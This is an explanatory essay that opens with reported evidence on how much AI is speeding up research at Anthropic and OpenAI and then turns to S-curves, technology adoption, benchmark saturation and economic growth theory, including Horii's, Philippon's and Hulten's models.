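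The staff surveys suggest that the loop has strengthened. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. If the newer model is less than four or five ECI points better than Mythos 5, the reported gain grew by more than 15 percent per point. But these figures come from informal polls and interviews in which people described their own work, so they are at least as uncertain as the earlier fourfold estimate. If labour again counts for a third of research effort, a 12-fold gain in labour raises effort only 2.3 times, which is close to the increase in pace that METR measured.

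Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR reported no significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much.

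METR also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and agreed that the models Anthropic had by mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). But METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic also measures how much of its research AI carries out, on a scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI alone). In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work. It did not work fully autonomously in any area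 that Anthropic measured.

Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate them. Even perfect ratings would not measure the strength of the loop. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took people as long as before, research would be only a third faster. But AI could also speed up research a lot without leading any of it, by making every researcher more productive.

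OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed.

### Naam's critique

Ramez Naam, a technology writer and novelist, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. Much of the difference could come from how far the self-reported gains increase research effort. If a fourfold gain for engineers raises research effort by only 3 percent per ECI point, the loop would have to be about five times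 stronger, which is at the lower end of Naam's range.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* also argues that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, that research has diminishing returns, and that faster progress will require exponentially more money and compute. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. These are good reasons to doubt a sudden explosion, but the λ/β estimate of about 1 already includes diminishing returns, so they shouldn't count against the loop a second time.

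Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. That was a fair reading of the public data in September, but METR's November findings weaken it, at least for Anthropic. He acknowledged that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that better data could change his conclusion.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects automated research to improve faster than Naam expects, because AI went from failing at simple sums to solving major mathematical problems in a few years. He thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and has many easy discoveries left. The comparison is strongest for improvements that agents can test quickly and with little compute. If a new training method's benefits appear only in a large run, agents would still have to wait for that run to finish.

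## Why single technologies and industries follow S-curves

METR's research agents found easy improvements to NanoGPT's training at first, and then almost none. Many technologies slow down similarly over years or decades, in a pattern called an S-curve. People use the term for at least three quantities: the share of possible users who have adopted a product, the product's technical performance, and the output of the industry that makes it. These level off for different reasons and at different times. For example, nearly every household in rich countries has owned a refrigerator for decades, but newer models have kept using less electricity.

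### Adoption

Adoption of a product levels off because fewer and fewer non-users are left to persuade. Suppose 1,000 farmers could plant a new kind of seed and 10 already do. Each user talks to ten other farmers a year and persuades one in ten of the non-users among them. Almost everyone the first 10 users meet is a non-user, so they persuade about 10 farmers a year. With 500 users, half the farmers they meet already plant the seed, but there are so many users that they persuade 250 a year. With 990 users, the number falls back to about 10 a year, because only 10 non-users are left.

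Let s be the share of farmers who use the seed, and let k be the number of farmers each user wins over in a year when hardly anyone else uses it (here, 1). Only a share 1 − s of the people a user meets can still convert, so

ds/dt = k s(1 − s).

This is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 100 percent. Dividing both sides by s(1 − s) and integrating gives

ln(s/(1 − s)) = ln(s₀/(1 − s₀)) + kt,

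where s₀ is the share at the start. The ratio of users to non-users, s/(1 − s), therefore grows exponentially the whole time, even while the share itself levels off. With k = 1, adoption takes 4.6 years to rise from 1 percent to half and another 4.6 years to reach 99 percent.

The classic evidence comes from hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that US farmers adopted from the 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to its use in states and smaller farming districts. The curves accounted for at least 98 percent of the variation, according to AcaWiki's summary of the study, *Hybrid corn*. Griliches (1960) added that adoption followed an S-curve almost everywhere, growing fastest near the midpoint, and that combines, corn pickers and other farm machines had spread the same way.

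The logistic curve let Griliches describe adoption in each area with three numbers: its start date, its speed and its ceiling. Some areas started late because breeders had not yet developed hybrids suited to them or because seed companies were slow to move in. Adoption goes from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling in 4.4 years if the speed, k, is 1, and in 8.8 years if k is 0.5.

A close fit doesn't prove that farmers persuaded one another. Adoption would also follow an S-curve if farmers never talked, but the price of seed fell steadily and each farmer switched as soon as it was profitable, provided that a few farmers gained a lot from the seed, most gained a moderate amount and a few gained little. The slow start does count against one simple alternative, in which everyone hears about the seed from the same advertisement and a fixed share of the remaining non-users switch each year, because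 adoption would then be fastest in the first year. Griliches later acknowledged that his curve treated time as essentially exogenous, meaning that the equation made adoption depend on time and did not include whatever drove it.

### Technical performance

Performance levels off when each improvement leaves less room for the next. An electric motor that turns half its electricity into motion can at most double its efficiency, while one that turns 90 percent into motion can improve by only another 11 percent. That limit comes from physics, but others apply only to a particular design. Propellers, for example, lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, which held back propeller aircraft but not jets.

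A performance curve, by contrast, starts slowly because few people work on a new technology and they don't yet know which parts of it matter most. The curve therefore depends on research effort as well as on the technology. A field that keeps hiring researchers can offset diminishing returns for a long time, as chipmakers did with Moore's law.

Sood and Tellis (2005), in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation*, looked for S-curves in 14 technologies from four markets and did not find them. Performance tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump. Rival technologies could also overtake each other more than once, or never. After several years without improvement, a manager might conclude that a technology had reached its limit when it was about to jump again.

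Costs have often fallen without any sign of an S-curve. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used early data on 62 technologies to predict their later costs. The best of six formulas was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A constant percentage fall per year did almost as well. *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) applied this yearly rule, with random shocks, to 53 technologies, and the model predicted the size of its own forecasting errors well.

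Neither rule has a point at which progress stops, so these studies are good evidence against expecting every measure of a technology to level off soon. They don't show that physical limits are unimportant, because the cost of a product can keep falling after one design reaches its limit if producers switch to another design, build larger factories or pay less for materials. Long cost records are also easier to find for technologies that succeeded.

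The largest test that supports the S-curve uses patents. In *The hunt for S-shaped growth paths in technological innovation*, Andersen (1999) divided US patents into 56 fields. She measured each field's accumulated technology between 1920 and 1990 by its patents over the previous thirty years, giving older patents less weight. After she removed the periods in which this stock declined, 140 growth periods were long enough to analyse, and 106 of them fitted a logistic curve well enough to pass her tests. She concluded that technologies tend to grow along S-curves.

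This result is weaker than it looks. Andersen's growth periods run from a low point to a peak, so by definition they start and end with growth close to zero and will often resemble an S. Adding up thirty years of patents also smooths out irregular steps like those that Sood and Tellis found. Some of the periods contain only five yearly observations, and the fitted curve has four adjustable numbers, so a close fit to those periods is almost guaranteed.

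Even if S-curves are common, their durations vary widely. Andersen measured how long each of the 106 curves took to rise from 5 to 95 percent of its ceiling. The rise took less than ten years for 34 curves and at least fifty years for six.

### The output of an industry

An industry slows down when most potential buyers already have its product, when its costs stop falling, or when rival products appear. If the product is durable, a saturated market can make output shrink. Suppose a refrigerator lasts 15 years and 10 million households each want one. If adoption follows a logistic curve with k = 0.5 per year, first-time purchases peak at 1.25 million a year. Once every household has a refrigerator, adoption stays at its ceiling, but the industry sells only replacements, about 670,000 a year.

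The economist Simon Kuznets studied this kind of slowdown in *Secular Movements in Production and Prices* (1930). According to Andersen, he found that the logistic curve described growing industries better than the Gompertz curve, an S-curve that grows fastest well before the halfway point. He also used patent records to connect the slowdown in output to the life cycle of the technology behind it.

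In *Retardation in the Growth of Industries*, Burns (1934) examined 104 continuous records of US production and trade, each covering 45 to 60 years after 1870. The growth rate declined in 92 of them. Trend growth in pig iron output, for example, fell from 8.5 percent a year in 1875 to 7.2 percent in 1885 and 5.9 percent in 1895. Growth slowed for all the minerals he studied, although no industry slowed without interruption.

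Some of the exceptions were only apparent. Whaling counted as accelerating because its decline had slowed. Cigarette production accelerated between 1880 and 1929, but when Burns included rougher figures going back to 1869, he found that its growth rate had fallen over the whole period.

Burns attributed this more to technical progress than to slower population growth, which he thought explained little because industries differed so much from one another. A new product quickly wins the buyers who like novelty, then has to win over people attached to what they already use. Before it succeeds, even newer products begin to take its customers.

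Progress in one industry can also reduce demand for another's output. US power stations burned 6.4 pounds of coal for each kilowatt-hour in 1902 but 1.68 pounds in 1929, so a ton of coal produced almost four times as much electricity. Cars and tractors replaced horses, which freed about 25 million acres of cropland between 1918 and 1930 and held back the production of oats and hay. Burns therefore saw the slowdown of individual industries as a sign of a healthy, inventive economy.

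However, a falling growth rate doesn't prove that growth follows an S-curve, because linear growth also slows in percentage terms and has no ceiling. Burns's figures show that slowing growth was normal, but not that most industries were approaching a limit.

Burns (1934) then asked, in *The Growth of Total Production*, whether the economy as a whole had slowed in the same way. The two best indexes of total US output grew on average by 3.7 and 3.8 percent a year between 1870 and 1930, but their growth rates fell by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points per decade. If the indexes are right, growth slowed substantially, from roughly 5 percent a year at the start to roughly 2 percent at the end.

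Burns thought the indexes exaggerated the slowdown in total output because they left out many new industries, which usually grow fastest. He compared two other indexes by the statistician Carl Snyder. Growth slowed slightly in the one that kept the same 49 series, but rose slightly in the one that added new series over time, up to 87. Burns concluded that total output had not slowed as sharply as most single industries, but he could not tell whether its growth had fallen a little or even increased. The steady long-run growth of US income per person makes a large slowdown less likely. New industries can make up for the ones that are slowing, so a sum of S-curves need not be an S-curve.

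### Why an S-curve rarely predicts its own ceiling

Suppose the first five annual counts of a product's users are 2,000, 3,200, 5,200, 8,300 and 13,200, and an analyst wants to know how many users it will eventually reach. The table compares two logistic curves fitted to those counts, one with a ceiling of 100,000 users and k = 0.5, and the other with a ceiling of a million and k = 0.472. All figures in the table are in thousands.

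| Year | Count | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 13.3 |
| 6 | | 29 | 33 |
| 8 | | 53 | 82 |
| 12 | | 89 | 370 |
| 20 | | 100 | 962 |

Both curves stay within 2 percent of every count, although one ceiling is ten times the other. A slightly smaller k offsets the higher ceiling. The curves separate clearly only around year 8, when the lower one has passed half its ceiling.

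Andersen dealt with this problem by accepting a curve only if the number of patents had already reached 60 percent of the curve's estimated ceiling. Before the halfway point, she could not be sure that growth wasn't exponential. Her rule makes sense for a historian, but a forecaster needs to estimate the ceiling much earlier.

Even a ceiling that fits the data well may last only until the next wave of growth. In Andersen's data on image and sound equipment, the curve for 1924 to 1932 levels off at a patent stock of about 7,200. A second curve, which starts in 1955 and could not have been predicted from the first, has a ceiling of about 26,500.

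Burns knew that such extrapolations could mislead. The curves he used to measure slowdown eventually turn downwards, and they put the peak of US aluminium production in 1924 and the peak of steel production in 1929. He warned readers not to treat these dates as predictions, and thought both industries' real peaks were probably in the distant future.

Better forecasts of a ceiling use information from outside the curve, such as the number of possible users or a physical limit. The ceiling for hybrid corn was easier to forecast because farmers couldn't plant it on more than all their corn land. But the practical ceiling can move when the product improves. Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, studied the spread of semi-dwarf (short-stemmed) wheat varieties in the United States. A standard logistic curve fitted the data less well than a model in which the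 ceiling and the technology could change and farmers could give up the new varieties.

### Test scores that stop at 100 percent

Scores on a test can follow an S-curve even when the ability it measures grows steadily. The best AI score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was about 5 percent in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version of the set. A later model can gain at most 2.4 percentage points on it, however much better it is at mathematics.

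Suppose that all the problems on a test are equally hard and that a model's odds of solving one (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) triple with each new generation. If the first generation scores 5 percent, successive generations score as follows.

| Generation | Odds of success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.47 | 32% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 59% |
| 4 | 4.3 | 81% |
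| 5 | 13 | 93% |
| 6 | 38 | 97.5% |
| 7 | 115 | 99.1% |

The odds triple with each generation, but the score rises by 27 points between the second and third generations and by less than 2 between the sixth and seventh. This is the logistic curve from the adoption example, with odds in place of the ratio of users to non-users. If the odds had risen ninefold in the last step instead of threefold, the score would have been 99.7 percent, a difference of half a point. On a test with a few dozen problems, that is less than one problem is worth, so nobody could tell from the score that progress had sped up.

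The same distortion occurs at the bottom of the scale. A model whose chance of solving each problem rises from 0.01 percent to 0.1 percent has improved tenfold, but it will probably still score zero. When scores start to climb, the ability may seem to have appeared suddenly.

A test score that levels off near 100 percent doesn't show whether the underlying ability is speeding up, growing steadily or standing still. A score that stalls at 60 percent for several years is more informative because better models could still score higher, provided that the remaining problems have correct answers. To track progress after a test is saturated, researchers need problems that current models still fail.

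## How S-curves add up to linear, exponential or faster growth

When one technology levels off and another takes over, the succession of S-curves keeps the total growing. People often use this pattern to explain steady exponential growth, but the shape of the growth depends on how large the new curves are and how often they arrive.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, and every ten years a new industry starts that will eventually add another 100. Once this pattern is well under way, each industry takes ten years to reach the stage the previous one is at now, so total output rises by 100 units every decade. The long-run pace is the same whether an industry takes fifteen years to mature or fifty. S-curves of equal size that start at equal intervals therefore add up to linear growth, and the growth rate falls from about 7 percent a year in the first decade to about 1 percent in the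 ninth.

Growth is exponential if new curves arrive at regular intervals and each is proportional in size to the total already reached. If one new industry appears each decade and eventually matches the whole existing economy, output doubles every decade. Performance also grows exponentially if each new technique multiplies it by a constant factor. If the factor rises or the techniques arrive at ever shorter intervals, growth is super-exponential. The table compares equal curves with curves that double the total, first at ten-year intervals and then at intervals that shrink by 10 percent each time.

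| Wave | Total with equal curves | Yearly growth | Total with doubling curves | Yearly growth, equal intervals | Yearly growth, shrinking intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 7.2% | 200 | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 300 | 4.1% | 400 | 7.2% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 400 | 2.9% | 800 | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 600 | 1.8% | 3,200 | 7.2% | 11.1% |
| 9 | 1,000 | 1.1% | 51,200 | 7.2% | 17.5% |

With shrinking intervals, the nine waves take 61 years instead of 90, and infinitely many would fit into a century.

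Equal curves can also produce exponential growth, but only if more of them start each decade, such as one new industry in the first decade, two in the second and four in the third. If each new curve is half the size of the last, the total levels off and is itself roughly an S-curve.

These cases fit the equation dA/dt = kAᵖ. If curves arrive at a steady pace and their size is proportional to Aᵖ, the growth exponent p is 0 when all curves are the same size and 1 when the size of new curves is proportional to the total, A. So the claim that S-curves sum to an exponential assumes that p is 1, and anyone who makes it must explain why the size of new curves should grow in proportion to the economy.

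### Why new curves might grow with the economy

One reason is that some ideas raise productivity everywhere. A scheduling method that saves every factory 1 percent of its costs is worth ten times as much in an economy ten times the size. In many growth models, each invention multiplies productivity by the same factor.

But the same research effort must then keep producing equally large percentage improvements, however advanced the technology already is. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2023) calls this a knife-edge condition because growth stays steady only if the exponent on existing technology is exactly 1. Charles Jones described that value as "a completely arbitrary degree of increasing returns" in the 1995 paper that introduced his research equation.

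An exponent slightly below 1 would also fit the steady growth of the past 150 years. With constant research effort and an exponent of 0.95, growth would have slowed only from 2 percent to 1.7 percent over that time, which would be hard to notice. With an exponent of 0.7, it would have slowed to about 1 percent. But most measured exponents are much lower than 0.95.

Rising research effort can make up for a low exponent, as it did when the number of researchers grew. A richer economy can spend more on research, but this doesn't automatically increase research effort, because researchers' wages rise with income too. If an economy always spends 3 percent of its income on research and wages keep pace with income per person, it employs a constant share of its workforce as researchers. The number of researchers then grows only as fast as the population.

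New ideas may also come from combining old ones. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models invention as the pairing of existing ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make almost 500,000. The number of possible ideas soon grows faster than any exponential, so growth becomes limited by the resources available to develop them into something useful. In the model, growth then settles at a constant percentage rate that depends on the share of income the economy invests. This result holds if developing an idea takes goods, which a richer economy has more of, but not if it takes a fixed amount of researchers' time.

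*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) treats each idea as a recipe, a combination of ingredients whose quality is random and unknown until somebody tries it. The economy uses the best recipe found so far. If very good recipes are rare enough, each doubling of the total number tried improves the best one by only a fixed amount. Doubling that total every decade would therefore produce linear growth.

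Adding ingredients changes the result because each new one doubles the number of possible recipes. Ten ingredients make about a thousand combinations, 20 make about a million and 40 make about a trillion. The best recipe is about twice as good with 20 ingredients as with ten, and twice as good again with 40. Productivity therefore grows exponentially if the number of ingredients does, which in Jones's model depends on a growing number of researchers. Recombination explains how exponential growth can continue when excellent ideas are very rare, but it still needs an input that grows exponentially. It also needs a way to search the combinations, since 100 ingredients make about 10³⁰, far too many to test one by one.

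### Steady GDP growth without exponential products

Horii's own answer is that real GDP can grow exponentially even if nothing in the economy does. Statisticians compare the output of two neighbouring years at a common set of prices to get a growth rate, then compound the yearly rates to get a level. Steady growth in real GDP therefore shows that the yearly rates were stable, but the products behind them may have changed completely.

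In Horii's example, a company introduces a medicine for a new infectious disease each period and sells one unit at a price of 2. In the next period, it sells one more unit at a price of 1. The disease then disappears and production stops. Each period, the economy makes two units, one of the newest medicine and one of the previous one.

At current prices, this period's output is worth 2 + 1 = 3. Last period's output was one unit of a medicine that now costs 1 and one unit of a medicine that has just disappeared, which Horii also values at 1. That output is worth 2 in total, so real GDP has grown by 50 percent. It grows by 50 percent in every later period too, and after ten periods it is 58 times its starting value, though the economy still makes two units per period. Valuing output at the previous period's prices, as many countries do, would give 100 percent growth here, but Horii shows that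 the two methods agree when the periods are very short.

This kind of growth requires that new goods keep arriving, that each good become cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, and that spending on very old goods be limited. The number of new goods per year can stay constant, so equal S-curves that start at equal intervals are enough.

In Horii's fuller model, population is constant and past inventions don't make new ones any easier. Researchers introduce a constant number of goods each year, and producers then learn to make each good more efficiently. Writing q for a good's productivity, which starts at 1,

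dq/dt = bqᵖ, with p between 0 and 1.

Each good improves at the rate b when it is new and more slowly as it ages, but it never reaches a ceiling. Its price falls as its productivity rises. Let ε be the percentage increase in the amount of a good people buy when its price falls by 1 percent. Horii assumes that ε is below 1 for cheap goods, since nobody wants unlimited amounts of a single product. People therefore spend less on a cheap good as its price falls further, which leaves more money for newer goods.

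Real GDP grows at the average rate of improvement across all goods, with each good weighted by how much people spend on it. In the long run this comes to

g = b(p − ε)/(1 − ε).

In one of Horii's numerical examples, b is 4 percent, p is 0.9 and ε is 0.8, which gives growth of 2 percent a year. A new good improves by 4 percent a year, and a 250-year-old good by 2 percent. Improvement slows for every good, but the average rate stays the same because spending keeps moving to newer goods that are still improving quickly.

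In this model, growth continues for any p above ε, which is an advantage over the knife-edge models, which need a parameter to take an exact value. But the growth rate is still sensitive to p. In the example, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.85 halves growth to 1 percent, and at 0.8 growth stops in the long run. The numbers are illustrative, so the 2 percent growth rate isn't evidence that actual products follow this pattern.

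If people lose interest in older goods at a constant yearly rate, growth in the model stays positive whatever the value of ε. Horii therefore concludes that advertising that attracts people to newer goods raises measured growth, even if the goods' appeal is an illusion.

More invention doesn't permanently speed up growth in the basic model either. If research becomes 10 percent more productive, the number of new goods per year eventually rises by 10 percent. Growth rises at first, but returns to its old rate once the economy also has 10 percent more old goods.

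An earlier model by the economist Alwyn Young came closer to a sum of true S-curves because it limited how far producers could improve each good. Horii notes that Young had to assume this limit rose exponentially from older goods to newer ones to keep growth constant. Horii avoids that assumption by letting spending move between goods.

How fast people become better off in Horii's model depends on the measure. Without obsolescence, their satisfaction rises linearly in the model's own units. But the income they would need today to be as satisfied as people in the future rises faster than exponentially the further ahead those people live. Beyond a certain date, no income today is enough, because money can't buy goods that don't exist yet. Horii asks whether anyone would choose to live 200 years ago with an unlimited budget. Real GDP captures only part of the benefit from new goods.

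Most products improve more slowly as they mature. Horii treats computers as a remarkable exception, because their quality has improved at a roughly constant rate for decades.

### Evidence that productivity grows linearly

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, questions whether productivity has grown exponentially. He studied total factor productivity (TFP), which The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* describes as roughly a technology multiplier that makes capital and labour more productive. Economists can't measure TFP directly, so they calculate it as the part of output growth left after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour.

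Philippon fitted a straight line and an exponential to US TFP from 1947 to 1983 and extended both to 2019. Both fitted the first period well, but the exponential then rose far above actual TFP while the line stayed close. With its 1947 level set to 1, TFP rose by about 0.0245 each year, so its growth rate fell from 2.45 percent at first to 1.2 percent after forty years and 0.9 percent by 2019. On this account, the productivity slowdown that has puzzled economists occurred because TFP rose by a constant amount each year, which was a shrinking percentage of its growing level.

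When TFP grows linearly, income rises by more each year, because better technology also makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital. With the exponent of 0.3 on capital that Philippon uses, output per hour rises with TFP to the power 1.43, so a doubling of TFP raises output per hour 2.7 times. The percentage growth of income still tends towards zero.

Over longer periods, the line has occasionally become steeper. Philippon finds one break in US TFP since 1890, around 1930, which he links to the large-scale use of electricity. For earlier centuries, he uses British income per person and finds breaks between 1650 and 1700, and again around 1830. Within each era, growth resembles a sum of equally sized S-curves, and the next era's curves are larger. Horii points out that growth would fade in the very long run unless the steps between eras also grew exponentially.

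Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested the idea more formally. (Callum Jones is a different economist from Charles Jones.) They compared an additive model, in which TFP rises by a certain amount each year, with an exponential model, in which it rises by a certain percentage. Both the amount and the percentage could drift over time. They scored each model on its ten-year forecasts for the United States, using data from 1890 to 2022. The test was inconclusive with data up to 1960. With data up to 2022, the probability of the additive model was close to 1, even when the starting probabilities strongly favoured the exponential model.

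The additive model also forecast better in most of the 23 countries examined. The exponential model's errors on ten-year forecasts were 30 to 60 percent larger.

This is good evidence that assuming a constant percentage growth rate is a poor way to forecast TFP a few decades ahead. It is weaker evidence that TFP growth is linear, because the test compares only two models. Jones and colleagues could not reject a curve that bends upwards less strongly than an exponential, such as growth with an exponent of one-half. They also warn that the calculated probabilities are sensitive to statistical assumptions.

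The result also depends on the scale, as it does for chess progress. Many economists measure technology by how much it multiplies labour alone, rather than labour and capital together. If TFP rises in a straight line, that measure curves upwards, because it is proportional to TFP to the power 1.43. One of the TFP series that Philippon examined, which counts better education as an improvement in labour, has slowed even relative to a straight line.

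The breaks limit what the additive model can predict. Neither model could predict the change of the 1930s, so their forecasts for the 1950s were too low. In the estimates by Jones and colleagues, the yearly step rose from about 0.02 before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950, with TFP set at 1 in 1890. Over a century, a jump of that size matters more than the difference between a line and a gentle curve. Such breaks may also explain why US income has stayed near its 2 percent trend since 1870 even though TFP has grown linearly for decades at a time. If so, continued growth at 2 percent would require another break.

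If TFP has grown by the same amount each year, it has taken a rapidly growing research effort to achieve this. In Charles Jones's research equation, constant yearly progress with rising effort implies that the exponent on existing technology is below zero. With a fixed research staff, TFP would then rise by less each year, so its growth would be slower than linear.

### Why the total is smoother than its parts

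The total can be far smoother than the curves that make it up, whatever its shape. Suppose an industry's growth rate in a given year typically differs from its average by 10 percentage points. If an economy consists of n equally large industries that vary independently, booms in some offset slumps in others, and the economy's growth rate typically differs from its average by 10/√n points. That is 2 points with 25 industries, 1 point with 100 and 0.1 points with 10,000.

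The square root appears because independent deviations partly cancel. With 100 industries, the deviations typically add up to only ten times a single one. Dividing by 100 then gives an average that deviates a tenth as much as a single industry.

A technology that every industry uses breaks this independence. When factories switched to electric motors, industries with otherwise little in common improved at the same time. If ρ is the correlation between any two industries, which is 0 when they vary independently and 1 when they move in step, the typical deviation becomes

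10 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Even a correlation of 0.1 between industries raises the deviation for 100 of them from 1 point to 3.3, and with infinitely many it would still be 3.2. Technologies used across many industries can therefore cause waves in total output that don't average out, however many industries there are. Averaging also works less well when industries differ greatly in size, because 99 small industries can't offset a slump in one that makes up half the economy.

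Growth can be smooth without being exponential, although people sometimes take a smooth record as a sign of exponential growth. Averaging over many S-curves only removes the fluctuations. For example, ten thousand small, equal S-curves that arrive at a steady pace add up to a very smooth straight line.

### Moore's law as a succession of techniques

Growth in the number of transistors on a chip is the best-known case of S-curves that multiply. Chipmakers print circuits with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. They moved from a wavelength of 436 nanometres to 365, 248 and then 193. When 193 nanometres became too coarse, they put water between the lens and the chip to sharpen the image and printed some layers in several passes. Around 2019, they began mass production with extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres.

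Transistors also changed shape. Very small flat transistors leaked too much current, so in the early 2010s chipmakers raised the channel, which carries the current, into a fin. About a decade later, they began to surround the channel completely with the gate, which switches the current on and off.

Each technique for shrinking transistors had a limit, but the next one started from the density already reached. If one technique fits four times as many transistors on a chip and its successor another four times, the gains multiply to sixteenfold. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,300 transistors in 1971. Doubling that number every two years for fifty years would give 77 billion, and Apple's largest laptop chip of 2021 had 57 billion.

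This success doesn't show that a new technique always arrives in time. Companies began work on extreme ultraviolet light decades before they needed it, and the succession of techniques depended on a rapidly growing research effort. Moore's law is also famous partly because it describes a measure that kept growing. Another measure of the same chips, clock speed (the number of steps a processor takes per second), rose quickly until the mid-2000s and then stalled at a few billion because faster chips overheated. Later techniques have raised it only slowly.

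### Whether paradigms arrive ever faster

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, made the stronger claim that growth in computing is super-exponential, because each paradigm, or basic type of machinery, follows an S-curve and new paradigms arrive faster and faster. He counted five paradigms: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits, which Moore's law describes. By his figures, the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by around 2000.

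Going by approximate dates, the first interval between computing paradigms was long and the next three were short, but the intervals didn't keep shrinking. Electromechanical tabulators processed the US census of 1890, relay computers appeared around 1940, and vacuum-tube computers followed within about five years. Transistors replaced tubes in the late 1950s, and integrated circuits entered computers in the 1960s. Integrated circuits have now lasted about sixty years, longer than any earlier paradigm. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional molecular computing to take over. Manufacturers now stack some chips in layers, but those are still integrated circuits.

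The result depends on what counts as a paradigm. Counting every new wavelength of light would give many more paradigms. But chipmakers took around fifteen years to get from 193 nanometres to extreme ultraviolet, longer than they took to get from 248 to 193.

Prices can test Kurzweil's claim that computing progress sped up during the twentieth century, without anyone having to define a paradigm. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) found that progress became much faster around the Second World War. That supports the claim, though a single break isn't continuous acceleration. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the computing speed a dollar buys in graphics processors, the chips now used for most AI, doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. Kurzweil's trend would have required doublings in less than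 a year. Chips designed for AI calculations have improved faster than this general measure, but part of their gain comes from using less precise numbers.

Kurzweil also plotted milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, with ever-shorter gaps between them. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, objected in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that such a chart would appear to accelerate towards the present whenever it was drawn. People divide recent history into more events than the distant past, so a list may have separate entries for the telephone and the personal computer but only one for thousands of years of stone tools.

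## How fast and slow sectors combine into the growth of the whole economy

Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, estimates that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Over the same half-century, US income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year. How much a fast sector adds to total growth depends on its share of the economy and how that share changes as its products get cheaper.

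### Hulten's theorem

Suppose a sector that produces 5 percent of GDP becomes 10 percent more productive. With the same workers and machines it now makes 10 percent more, and at current prices the extra output is worth 0.5 percent of GDP. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved that this calculation also works for a whole economy whose sectors buy from one another. Total productivity growth g is the average of the sectors' growth rates, each weighted by the sector's share of GDP:

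g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

A sector's share is measured by its value added, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other sectors. The theorem requires that markets are perfectly competitive and that doubling all of a sector's inputs doubles its output (Foerster, Hornstein and colleagues, 2019, *Aggregate Implications of Changing Sectoral Trends*).

If productivity grows by 40 percent a year in a sector with 5 percent of GDP and by 1 percent in the rest, total growth is 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 1, or about 3 percent. Next year's growth depends on next year's shares of GDP, which change because the fast sector's products keep getting cheaper.

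How the shares change depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one product becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, people buy σ percent more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, purchases rise by a smaller percentage than the price falls, so people spend a smaller share of their income on the cheaper product. The table assumes that prices fall at the same rate as productivity rises.

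| σ | Fast sector's share now | After 10 years | After 20 years | Total growth now | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 21% | 58% | 3.0% | 9.3% | 24% |

The fast sector improves by 40 percent a year in every row. When σ is 0.5, it soon has little effect on total growth, but when σ is 1.5, it comes to make up most of the economy.

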